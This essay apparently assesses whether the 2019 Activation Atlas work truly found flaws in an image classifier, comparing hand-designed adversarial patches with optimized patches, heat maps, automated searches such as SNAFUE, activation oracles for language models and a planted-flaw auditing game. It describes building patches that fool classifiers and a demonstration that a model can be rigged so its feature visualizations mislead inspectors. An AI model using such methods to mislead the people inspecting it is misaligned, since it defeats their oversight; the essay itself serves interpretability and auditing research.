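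Other biases don't have the structure of the noodle case. VentureBeat mentioned a popular model, trained on an open image dataset, that struggled to recognize Asian brides in ethnic dress. The likely cause is too few photographs, and a detector that the network never learned leaves no odd icon in the atlas. The atlas can still contain hints of such gaps. Carter and colleagues saw that the people in the mixed4c atlas had a uniform skin colour and suspected that this reflected the training data, though they reported no test of whether it affected the network's answers. WIRED gave a worse example, in which image classifiers had labelled people of some races as gorillas. That failure looks more like a confusion between images that the network processes similarly, which makes it closer to the baseball case than to the noodle case that OpenAI had singled out.

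## Whether the patch tests show the atlas was read correctly

Pasting a baseball into one photograph of a whale proved that the network could make that mistake, but not that the researchers knew why, since many things could make the network switch a single photograph to a similar class. Most of the evidence for Premise A, that Carter's team read the atlas correctly, comes from a larger experiment near the end of the Distill article, in which they pasted dozens of pictures into thousands of photographs.

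### The bulk test

For each of their three comparisons, Carter and colleagues made ten patches, one of which was the locomotive, the baseball or the noodles. They pasted each patch into 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the class they were trying to disguise and counted how often the network's top prediction became the target class. The measure is strict, since a baseball that makes the network label a grey whale "baseball" instead of "great white shark" counts as a failure.

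The network switched to the target class in about two photographs out of five. When the team used the best of the image's four corners and the most effective patch size, it switched in about one out of two. These are averages, and success rates varied widely between patches. OpenAI reported 45% for the noodles and 93% for the best patch.

The gain from choosing the corner is surprisingly small. Suppose that each corner gave a patch a fresh, independent 40% chance of success on any photograph. Trying all four would then succeed with probability

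$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^4 \approx 0.87$$

If position made no difference, the success rate would stay at 40%. The observed rate of 50%, which includes any gain from the team's choice of size, is much closer to 40% than to 87%. Success must therefore depend mainly on the particular patch and photograph.

The averages don't show which of those two matters more. Suppose five of the ten patches work 80% of the time in any corner, independently, and the other five never work. The average is 40%, and taking the best of four corners raises it to 50%, because the good patches succeed almost every time and the bad ones still fail. Success then depends almost entirely on choosing the right picture. Suppose instead that all ten patches flip the same two-fifths of the photographs, those in which the target class was already a close second. The choice of picture would then hardly matter, and a success would be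 little evidence that anyone understood the network. OpenAI's figures of 45% and 93% rule out the extreme version of this second case, but it is probably partly true, since photographs differ in how close they are to the border between two classes.

Carter and colleagues warned that some icons lead to weaker patches, or ones that fail, and that they had tested only one model. They also don't explain how they chose the ten patches in each set. If they tried thirty and kept the best ten, the averages overstate how often a reading of the atlas leads to a working patch, though the readings behind the successful patches could still be correct. Testing only one model is now a less serious concern. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) reports an automated search on a different classifier, ResNet18, that found working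 patches for all nine published attacks of this kind on ImageNet networks, including three from the atlas. In most cases the search found features similar to those people had originally identified.

### What else could have changed the label

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the patch hid part of the whale. If a patch covers the tip of the fin, the whale's logit may fall far enough for the runner-up to win, and the runner-up may well be the shark. The baseball would then be irrelevant. To check for this, Carter and colleagues compared each attack with a patch of random noise covering the same area. The experiment with the larger ball also counts against this explanation, because the network's answer changed to "baseball", which hiding more of the whale can't explain.

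Random noise is a poor control, though, because it lacks the outline, smooth surfaces and natural colours that a photograph of a ball shares with one of a teapot. To find out whether the baseball itself mattered, the team needed to paste in teapots, sofas and bicycles and count how often the network answered "great white shark". A rate of 40% is impressive if unrelated objects flip 2% of whale photographs, but the atlas deserves very little credit if they flip 35%. Carter and colleagues describe no such control. They do remark that some icons gave patches with no effect, which is indirect evidence that not just any picture will work.

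Even a complete set of controls would not show why the network associates baseballs with sharks. The team's explanation is that red stitching looks like teeth and gums. But the same detector, at the last layer before the output, also supported many other ball classes, so it may respond to something more general, such as a pale round object with a sharp edge, and the stitching may be incidental. Google's announcement presented the whale picture as a test of whether the network confuses stitching with an open mouth, but the result would have been the same under either explanation. Testing golf balls, which have no red stitching, would help to separate the two. If they turned whales into sharks as often as baseballs did, the association would be real, but red stitching would not explain it.

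Whether the explanation is right matters more for some uses than others. The patch tests are enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the network has a strange link between baseballs and sharks. But anyone who wants to predict what else will set off the detector, or to collect photographs that would train the fault away, also needs the right explanation. For example, adding pictures of stitched leather to the training set would not help much if the network is responding to roundness.

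Carter and colleagues could have checked their explanation more directly, because the logits are a simple sum over positions at mixed5b. For any one photograph, they could have computed how much each of the 49 positions contributed to the shark's lead over the whale, before and after adding the ball. If their explanation is right, most of the change should come from positions near the ball, and the activation vectors there should point in roughly the same direction as the one behind the stitching icon. Replacing those vectors with the originals should restore the answer "grey whale". They report no such intervention. They changed the picture and observed the label, so the steps in between are inferred.

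Testing the patches on training photographs is less of a problem. A network usually fits the photographs it was trained on better than new ones, so it should be more confident that a training picture of a whale is a whale, and the picture should be harder to flip. The patches would probably work more often on new photographs. But the team drew the atlas from the same collection they tested on, so a fresh set of photographs would have been a cleaner check of their reading.

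### Pasting in a piece of the target class

A patch might also work just because it shows something associated with the target class. Someone who wants a network to classify an image as a shark can paste in part of a photograph of a shark without knowing anything about the network's internals. The 2019 test included no comparison with patches chosen this way, but the 2022 study of ResNet18 did.

Casper and colleagues paired each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the five classes the network most confused it with. For each of these 5,000 pairs, their search picked ten natural pictures from about 265,000. They pasted each picture at random places into photographs of the starting class and recorded how often the network gave the target label, subtracting cases in which it had already given that label without the patch. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time. As a control,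 they cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them just as strictly, and 10.4% of these succeeded at least half the time.

So the simple method did better than the clever one, which undercuts using a success rate as a measure of understanding. When two classes are similar, pasting a picture from one onto a photograph of the other will sometimes change how the network classifies it, and an attacker who knows nothing about the network can use that. The 40% success rate from 2019 has no such baseline, and crops of sharks might have flipped 20% of the whale photographs or 70%.

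The control does not show that the baseball worked for the same reason a piece of shark would. A photograph of a whale with part of a shark in the corner does contain some shark, so "great white shark" is a defensible label for it, as it would not be if the corner held a baseball. The 2022 search was also restricted in a way that the control presumably was not. Casper and colleagues discarded any picture for which the network, shown the picture alone, ranked the target class among its ten most likely answers. They were looking for pictures that should not work, and still found two-thirds as many successes as crops of the target object produced.

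The percentages from the two studies also can't be compared directly. The 6.9% is the share of patches that passed a threshold, whereas the 40% is the share of photographs that changed label, averaged over patches. The networks and the rules for placing the patches differed too. Still, only about a tenth of the crops in the control fooled ResNet18 at least half the time, even after screening, so pieces of the target class are usually weak patches. If InceptionV1 is at all similar, it seems fair to infer that a general resemblance to the target would rarely let a hand-designed patch succeed 93% of the time. This is only a rough inference, especially since 93% was the best result and the team may have used larger patches.

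For the noodles, the related-picture explanation hardly differs from the team's own. If the team was right that wok photographs often contain noodles, a crop from the middle of one would often show noodles. A patch that works because it belongs with the target class is then what they claimed to have found. Their reading of the noodle icon is the easiest of the three to believe and the least surprising.

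All three of the 2019 comparisons involved classes that look alike, which must have made the flips easier. Two later experiments suggest how much easier. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) chose target classes at random and pasted photographs of the target into other pictures. The network's average confidence in the target was 0.0024, or 0.0018 when they used crops from the centre of the photographs. Confidence spread evenly over the 1,000 classes would be 0.001 for each, so the pasted pictures had almost no effect. In the 2022 study, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell tried to make the network mistake items of clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines and street signs. They made 100 such attacks with ten patches each, and only one of the 1,000 patches succeeded at least half the time, compared with 69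 in every 1,000 between similar classes.

The atlas team's reading may still be right, but this limits what they can claim from it. They found features that decide between similar classes, which their comparison plot is designed to show. The approach can fail even between such classes. The 2021 study applied a method modelled on the atlas to Indian and African elephants, which share most of their features, and found no sign that feature visualization could suggest a useful patch.

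### Hand-designed patches and optimized ones

Carter and colleagues said plainly that optimized adversarial patches are "far more effective" than theirs. Brown and colleagues, who introduced those patches in 2017, had a program adjust the pixels of a patch $p$ to solve

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the target class, such as "toaster", and $A$ pastes the patch into a photograph $x$ at a location $l$ after a random transformation $t$, such as a rotation or resizing. The program raises the average log-probability of the target over many photographs, locations and transformations, so the patch works nearly anywhere. Brown and colleagues tested each size of patch on 400 random photographs. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did poorly. They suggested that a classifier trained to give one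 label per image learns to detect the most salient item, and that an optimized patch can be more salient than any real object.

So an optimized patch beats a real piece of the target class by a wide margin across unrelated scenes. The hand-designed patches are clearly inferior as attacks. They work less often, and Carter's team tried them only on photographs of a similar class. Carter and colleagues valued them because people had made them "from their understanding of the model", and because they seemed to exploit the model at a higher level of abstraction than pixels.

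The argument behind this is good. An optimized patch can succeed even if nobody understands the network, whereas a person who pastes in a baseball is testing a specific guess that could easily have been wrong. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made the same point about optimized patches that resemble an object, which may work because of the object or because of a hidden pattern that nobody notices. To find out which, they pasted in ordinary pictures of the object. One of their patches, computed to make the network mistake bees for flies, contained coloured balls. They guessed that the balls mattered and put a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly.

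Two weeks after the atlas appeared, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was impressed for much the same reason. He was "pretty excited" that interpretability had become good enough for people to construct adversarial examples by hand, and this seemed to him "a clear demonstration that we are learning something real about the network."

Shah's verdict holds up if "something real" is read modestly. The atlas led the team to try a baseball and a steam locomotive, which they would have been unlikely to guess without it, and the 93% figure is hard to explain as luck. The tests establish associations between certain pictures and certain labels. The proposed explanation for these associations, that the model responds to stitching as it would to teeth and to a boiler as it would to an air tank, is plausible but untested.

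### Can people trust the icons?

Olah himself told WIRED, "With interpretability work, there's often this worry that maybe you're fooling yourself." The reporter explained the risk as one of imposing familiar visual concepts or settling for easy explanations. The same article opens with Carter showing feature visualizations to his daughter's second-grade class, where the children quickly recognized a dog's ear. This shows that people can agree on what an icon looks like, but not that the network treats it as a dog's ear.

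*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) measured how much feature visualizations help people predict what a network will do. It used InceptionV1, the same network as the atlas. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square hiding a different area, and chose the copy that would still excite a given unit more. A unit here is a single type of neuron averaged over all positions. All but one group also saw nine reference pictures associated with the unit. People without reference pictures got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing, apparently by assuming that the main object mattered. Those who saw feature visualizations got 68%, but those who saw ordinary photographs that excited the unit did about as well, at 66% to 67%, and so did those who saw a mixture. Two of the researchers took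 the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

An eight-point improvement is a weak basis for an audit. But performance varied a lot between units, with a few easy and many close to chance, and the atlas team could pursue only the icons that struck them. The experiment also used single units, while an icon in the atlas represents an average of whole activation vectors. The finding that ordinary photographs work about as well may be a bigger problem for the atlas, since its main innovation over Karpathy's earlier map was to replace photographs with feature visualizations. The atlas could still have an advantage in showing thousands of patterns at a glance, which this experiment didn't test.

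Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with control over a model can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. In one demonstration, they added a small circuit to InceptionV1, with a detector that tells photographs from synthetic images. The feature visualization of a unit that responded to feathers in photographs could then show a doughnut, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This would be a reason to doubt an atlas of a model whose developer had something to hide, but it is not a reason to doubt the baseball, because nobody had tampered with the atlas team's network.

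Geirhos and colleagues' experiment on the unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. They made a feature visualization for a class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by real photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. An image can therefore strongly activate the "cat" unit while activating earlier layers very differently from photographs of cats.

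This partly undermines an advantage Shah saw in the atlas. He thought it worked because it explains activations that real photographs cause, which people can be expected to make sense of. The activation vectors do come from photographs, but the icons drawn from them are synthetic images, and the network may process those differently and still produce the same vector. An icon at mixed5b that resembles stitching could owe some of its appearance to that difference. The result does not apply exactly, because Geirhos and colleagues made their images for the final classes, while an icon in the atlas has to match its target vector at the layer on display. Pasting in a photograph of a real baseball is a good safeguard because the test then no longer depends on the icon.

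They also proved a more general limit. A feature visualization shows roughly where a unit's response $f$ is at its highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest. Someone who knows only those two extremes can always guess the midpoint for a new image $x$, and will then be wrong by at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no other way of using the two pictures guarantees a smaller error, because any rule that works for one network fails by at least this much for another with the same extremes. In practice, people bring other knowledge to the task and may do better. But the limit matters for multi-use features in particular. A picture of what excites a detector most need not show the other things that excite it, so a detector for two different things may yield an icon of only one.

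Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside other methods, such as looking at real photographs. Carter's team did roughly this. They treated the odd icons as hints and tested them with pictures of real objects, so the icons' weaknesses led more to wasted guesses than to false conclusions. It is still hard to know which hints to test. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports the three icons that the team found strange, but the team would not have tested a misleading icon that looked sensible. A study of newer vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), scored people's confidence in naming a feature separately from the accuracy of the name. Its examples include features that people named confidently but wrongly, so an investigator's confidence is a poor guide to which icons need checking.

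## Whether the same flaws could be found without looking inside

Carter and colleagues gave up part of Premise B in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, where they conceded that a different approach would most likely be better for finding such patches systematically. Their defence was that the atlas had first alerted them to the patches. Both statements can be true, because thinking of a test and running it thousands of times are different tasks. But the defence describes what happened in 2019 and doesn't settle whether anyone needed an atlas to have the idea.

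An investigator can look for flaws like these by testing the network from the outside, reading its internals as the atlas team did, or having a program search the internals.

### Counting noodles and studying mistakes

The link between noodles and woks is the easiest of the three flaws to find from outside. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so it doesn't record which woks have noodles in them, but InceptionV1 has a class for carbonara that could help detect them. A tester could run the photographs of woks and frying pans through the network and compare how often "carbonara" gets a high score. If the atlas team guessed right about the training photographs, this would happen more often with the woks. Pasting noodles into pictures of frying pans would then show whether the network relies on the noodles, again without access to its internals.

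The pasting matters because counts can show only that a feature is correlated with a class, not what a network has learned. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) calls a feature "correlated" with a class if it often appears with the class but also appears without it, "spurious" if a classifier has picked it up as evidence for the class, and "harmful" if it is enough on its own to produce the label.

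Still, counting has led researchers to real flaws in models that handle text. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus contains 570,000 pairs of sentences, and a network trained on it has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a word $w$ and a label $c$, researchers can compute

$$\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

which is high when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would produce. Researchers who did this found that the two words most strongly tied to "contradiction" were "sleeping" and "nobody". Later, Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked inside a network trained on the corpus and found single neurons that fired for those same words. They exploited one of them by changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the network wrongly decided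 that this contradicted a sentence about three women preparing a meal. In this case, counting words and reading neurons led to the same flaw.

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a network gives each label to photographs of each class. It would have helped Carter's team decide which of the 499,500 pairs of classes to compare, and all three pairs they chose would probably have stood out in it, since those are easy to mix up. It would have helped much less in finding the noodles. If 4% of frying-pan photographs contain noodles (the invented figure used earlier), only two of the 50 in ImageNet's validation set would, and two pictures are unlikely to stand out among the network's other mistakes. The team couldn't have found the baseball this way, because ImageNet presumably has no photograph of a ball beside a whale for the network to get wrong.

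One way round this shortage is to generate the photographs. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) did this in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, using only the outputs of the classifier they tested, a ResNet-50. They had an image generator make realistic photographs of, say, a fly, and collected the ones the classifier got wrong. A captioning model described these, and the generator made new pictures from the descriptions to test whether each description raised the error rate. The classifier mistook a fly for a bee 0.0014% of the time, but 0.72% when the fly was on a flower. It mistook a crayfish for a chainlink fence 0.00047% of the time, but 1.73% when the crayfish was in a net. Similar failures occurred with real photographs from Google's image search.

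Wiles and colleagues generated images until they had 20 mistakes of the kind they were studying, which at a rate of 0.00047% implies more than four million images of crayfish. Searching with an image generator is good at finding errors that could happen in ordinary use, such as errors on pictures of flies sitting on flowers. But a generator asked for a grey whale will hardly ever draw a baseball next to it, so this method would almost certainly miss the best-known flaw the atlas team found.

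A cruder outside test could find the baseball. Suppose a tester pastes each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which include 50 of baseballs, into 50 pictures of grey whales. A processor that classifies 2,000 pictures a second would get through the resulting 2.5 million in about 21 minutes. The tester would ignore any pasted photograph that the network considers shark-like on its own, then rank the rest by how often they produced "great white shark". If baseballs work as well as Carter's team reported, several baseball photographs should rank near the top. Repeating this for all 1,000 classes would take the same processor about two weeks.

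Read strictly, Premise B is false for the atlas's flaws, because a patient tester could find all of them without looking inside the network. But the tester would first have to think that pasting unrelated objects into photographs was worth two weeks of computing. The general idea of spurious correlations was already familiar by 2019. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a 2018 study of classifiers that failed to recognize a cow on a beach, without the usual grass. They also cite a pneumonia detector that worked badly at new hospitals because it had learned to tell which hospital an image came from. Olah's claim that the atlas can find unknown unknowns is therefore much more convincing for the baseball than for the noodles.

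### Reading neurons and heat maps

Like Carter's team, Mu and Andreas designed patches by reading a network's internals. They studied a ResNet-18 that recognizes scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. For each of the 512 neurons in one layer, a program searched for the logical formula that best described where in a picture the neuron fired. One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Each formula's score was the area where the neuron fired and the formula held, divided by the area where at least one of these was true. Mu and Andreas then checked which neurons contributed most to each class and looked for ones that seemed unrelated to it. A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and when they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed to "clean room".

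The formulas fit poorly on average, with a mean score of 0.099 out of 1 even when they could have up to ten terms. They still gave people ideas for patches that worked, which suggests that a rough description can provide a useful hint. However, the program could only build formulas from a fixed list of labelled concepts, so it could not describe a flaw that involved anything else.

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a model to describe neurons in ordinary words, using 60,000 descriptions that people had written of 20,000 neurons. They suspected that a neuron was a weak point if its description combined very different things. In an ImageNet ResNet18 they found one for animals and vehicles, which strongly influenced the scores for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated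 photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" class is for amphibious vehicles, so this answer was reasonable, although they presented it as an animal label with no connection to the pasted object. The test resembles pasting in a piece of the target class. The neuron may well have two uses, but this example shows only how easily people who expect a strange result can misread an ordinary one.

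Another experiment by Hernandez and colleagues makes a better case for looking inside. Some developers blur the faces in ImageNet before training to protect people's privacy. An outside tester, seeing a training set without recognizable faces and a network with no labels for types of face, would have little reason to suspect that the network had face-selective neurons. Using their neuron descriptions, Hernandez and colleagues nevertheless identified 142 such neurons across a set of models trained on blurred images, compared with 213 in the same models trained on ordinary images. A few seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what the blurring was for, but the models' labels would not reveal it directly.

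*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) appeared the month before the atlas and described a flaw very similar to the noodle one. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use his name for models that get the right answers from unintended cues.

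Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with a classifier's output score $f(x)$ for an image and passes it back, layer by layer, until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$. The shares add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

A heat map can show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. Researchers made such maps for an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. For some pictures of horses, the map was brightest in the lower left corner, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

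Test accuracy had not revealed the flaw, presumably because the test photographs had the same tags. Someone who paged through all the horse pictures might have spotted them, so here too outside testing could have succeeded. But people rarely examine thousands of training photographs, and they would have had to notice a small piece of text in the corner. The heat map showed Lapuschkin's team where to look. Unlike the atlas, their method does not require anyone to interpret what a neuron represents. Its output is the original photograph with some areas highlighted, which is harder to misread than a synthetic icon.

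### Handing the search to a program

Looking at heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin's team also had a program group the heat maps for each class by similarity. For horses, it separated four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other surroundings, and two on source tags in photographs of different shapes. For aeroplanes, in a neural network trained on the same collection, the program found a strategy the team had missed when inspecting the heat maps by hand. The software had added strips to the edges of each photograph to make it square, and the network had learned to use these strips, which were mostly plain blue for aeroplanes, as evidence of an aeroplane. Counting objects in the original photographs would not have exposed this, because the strips were not in them.

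Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features. Their program took the activations in the layer just before the output, weighted them by their contribution to the class, and found the main ways photographs of that class differed. It drew a feature visualization for each and kept the ten that most strongly produced the class label. A person then looked at the ten visualizations and five training photographs for each, which took about 45 seconds per class, or roughly 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful spurious features remained, in 233 classes. To confirm them without relying on the visualizations, the team searched for photographs that showed the feature but not the object. Several classifiers labelled bird feeders "hummingbird" and graffiti "freight car".

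This method is far more systematic than browsing an atlas, but it would discard the baseball. The reviewer accepted a feature only if the five training photographs consistently showed it, and photographs of sharks do not show baseballs. A feature that matters because it looks like part of the object fails this check, even if the network relies on it heavily.

Two methods by Stephen Casper and his co-authors can find both kinds of flaw. The earlier one, from *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, starts with an image generator, a network that turns numbers into realistic pictures. A program changes the activations in one of the generator's layers by an amount $\delta$ and pastes the resulting patch into photographs. It then adjusts $\delta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

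$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\big)\Big] + L_{\text{reg}}$$

This is nearly the calculation that Brown and colleagues used for optimized patches, with the same $A$, $x$, $l$ and $t$. $C$, the classifier under attack, is a ResNet50. $L$ is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to the target class $y$, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalizes patches full of fine, noisy detail. The main difference is that the program adjusts the generator instead of individual pixels, so the patch tends to contain things a person can name. People look over the patches, guess which object matters and paste in an ordinary picture of it. Casper and Nadeau's team used this method to find that adding a traffic light made the classifier label a bee as a fly.

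Optimizing patches worked better than feature visualization for making the ResNet50 mistake Indian elephants for African ones. The optimized patches suggested something blue, and pasting a blue object into photographs of Indian elephants did cause the error. The feature visualizations, which had suggested no useful patch, showed African elephants no bluer than Indian ones. Visualizing a class shows its typical features, which are little help when two classes share most of them. The optimized patch shows what changes the model's answer for photographs of Indian elephants. This isn't a completely fair test of the atlas, because its comparison plot does set one class against another, but nobody has reported finding the blue in one.

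The later method, called SNAFUE and described in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removes the step in which a person guesses the object. Given a starting class and a target class, it works as follows:

1. The program computes 30 patches with a generator, much as before, and keeps the ten that best produce the target label.
2. It runs these ten, along with 265,457 natural images, through the classifier and records each one's activation vector in the layer just before the output.
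3. It finds the 300 natural images whose vectors point in the directions closest to those of the computed patches, leaving out any that the classifier already associates with the target class.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the starting class, at random places, and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

SNAFUE uses the computed patches as a search query and the classifier's activations to find natural images that match it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell first tried SNAFUE on the nine published attacks mentioned earlier, three each from the atlas, Hernandez and colleagues, and the 2021 work with generators. It reproduced all nine automatically once people had supplied the pairs of classes.

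They then used a confusion matrix to choose the 5,000 pairs of similar classes that gave the 6.9% success rate reported earlier. For 963 of these pairs, the best patch flipped at least half of the photographs. For all but one pair, some patch flipped at least one photograph. Between clothing and traffic objects, almost no patch flipped half the photographs, but 54% flipped at least one. Flipping one photograph in 50 is a lenient test, and passing it depends more on a few borderline pictures than on what the network associates with a fire engine.

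SNAFUE's failures also matter to an auditor. It can only suggest objects in its image collection. Sometimes the patches it returns have nothing obvious in common, as with damselflies and dragonflies. Others share too many features. For two similar dog breeds, many patches had brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these the network was using. A person still had to interpret the patches. When the researchers tested a captioning model and ChatGPT on this task, the two summarized the sets of cats and children well, but described a set of black-and-white birds without mentioning the colouring that probably led the network to answer "killer whale".

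SNAFUE uses the network's internals mainly to save time. Pasting each of the 265,457 images into 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million classifications for each starting class. SNAFUE's default settings imply about 76,000 for each pair of starting and target classes, or roughly 380,000 for the five targets tried with each starting class, which is 35 times fewer. The real saving is smaller, because the steps that compute a patch take more computation than plain classifications, and because trying every image would cover all 999 possible targets instead of five. An outside tester with enough computing power could do the search without access to the internals. With either method, nobody has to understand the network before the results come in.

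### Flaws in the data and flaws in one network

SNAFUE attacked a ResNet18, while the atlas visualized an InceptionV1. The two networks have different designs, but both were trained on ImageNet. If the same objects fool both, the likely cause is something they share, most obviously the training photographs. This matters for Premise B because a flaw that comes from the data will probably appear in any network trained on it. A developer could then find the flaw by studying the data or by making an atlas of a smaller network trained on the same data, and confirm it in the real system by pasting pictures of the objects into test images.

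The nine reproduced attacks are suggestive evidence at best, because a search that tries 300 images per pair might find a patch that works even if the original would not. The resemblance, in most cases, between the patches found and the ones people had originally chosen is stronger evidence.

Neuhaus and colleagues provide better evidence for spurious correlations. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 photographs that showed the feature but not the object. They then measured how reliably a classifier gave the object's class a higher probability for test photographs of the object than for these. A perfect classifier would score 1. Their own ResNet50, in which they had found the features, scored 0.630. Two networks of different design, which were also trained only on ImageNet but were not used to choose the photographs, scored 0.850 and 0.882. Networks first trained on larger collections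 often scored higher, at around 0.92. The newer networks therefore shared the flaws, but to a lesser degree.

Some flaws appear in many networks, while others are specific to one. Mu and Andreas found that colouring the water blue changed "swimming hole" to "grotto" in many of the networks they tried, and concluded that the networks were picking up a bias in the training data. The igloo that changed "corridor" to "clean room" did not work across the networks, and they called it an artifact of the network they had studied. In Lapuschkin's case, the flaw depended on both the photographs and the network. The older classifier relied on the source tags, while a neural network trained on the same pictures of horses was hardly affected when the team cut the tags out.

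The baseball flaw is harder to classify. ImageNet doesn't force a network to distinguish stitching from teeth, so any network trained on it could confuse them, and whether a particular one does may depend on accidents of its training. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell similarly attribute some of SNAFUE's finds, such as cats that make envelopes look like cartons, to bias in the data, and others, such as red cars that suggest fiddler crabs, to the representations the network happened to learn. Studying a substitute network is least likely to help with flaws of the second kind.

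An outsider can sometimes fool a network without access to its weights. In 2021, Casper and Nadeau's team computed patches against a group of seven networks, then tested them on a ResNet50 outside the group. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction gave the target class an average probability above 0.1, which is low but about 40 times what pasting in photographs of the target achieved.

### The same question for language models

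Users of a language model can read the prompt, the answer and often a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. That is far more than the label an image classifier gives, so it is harder to show that an interpretability tool has found something new.

Activation oracles illustrate the problem. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activation vectors and answer questions about them in ordinary English, such as what the model is planning to do. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe a weakness in how researchers evaluate these tools, which they call text inversion. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just processed, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and work out an answer from it, as anyone who had read the text could. Its answer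 may be correct and still reveal nothing about the model's internal reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues tried to train oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations, not to rely on what the text already reveals. They had a language model cut a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. An oracle trained on such questions did better on their tests and gave less vague answers. They also asked an oracle to explain why a small model, Qwen3-8B, was about to reverse its own reasoning. With the activations from the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, better than Qwen3-8B did when it was given the full text and asked the same question. With only the final token's activations, the oracle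 scored 1.26.

The oracle beat the text-only reader, which is the kind of evidence Premise B needs. But a score of 2.10 out of 5 leaves most of the explanation missing, and a stronger model might have got more out of the same text. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings a person could reach the same insight by reading the chain of thought. They expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning in a single pass through the network, where an outside reader can't see it.

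## How reliably interpretability tools find flaws known to be there

Premise C concerns how often a tool finds a flaw that is present. Carter and colleagues did not try to measure this, and their three striking discoveries do not show that the method is reliable. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns that "not all class comparisons reveal" patches of this kind, but it doesn't report how many comparisons the team examined to get its three examples, or how many odd icons turned out not to indicate a flaw.

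Any search for flaws has four possible outcomes:

| | The network has the flaw | The network does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **The investigator flags it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The investigator does not flag it** | Miss | Correct pass |

The detection rate is the share of real flaws that the investigator flags:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The atlas article gives a count for only one of the four possible outcomes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections): it reports three hits. Some icons produced patches that did nothing, which are false alarms, but the article gives no count of them. The team could not have counted misses, because that requires learning about the flaws some other way. Three hits would be a detection rate of 100% if there were no misses, but 10% if there were 27.

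SNAFUE, the automated search of ResNet18, gives a rough idea of how many flaws there were for Carter's team to find. It found a patch that worked at least half the time for about 19% of the pairs of similar classes. The published record is consistent with Carter's team having looked at 15 pairs or 100. If InceptionV1 is about as vulnerable as ResNet18, roughly three of 15 pairs would have such a flaw, and the team found them all. Among 100 pairs, about 19 would, and the team missed about 16.

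### The auditing game

By late 2019, Olah's team at OpenAI was measuring its progress with an "auditing game", according to Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One researcher alters a trained network, for example to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher, given only the altered network, has to work out exactly what changed using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

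The rule about errors prevents the investigator from finding the flaw through outside testing. Because somebody planted the flaw, the players know afterwards whether the investigator found it. Olah hoped that reliable success against a human opponent would carry over to more serious problems in future systems.

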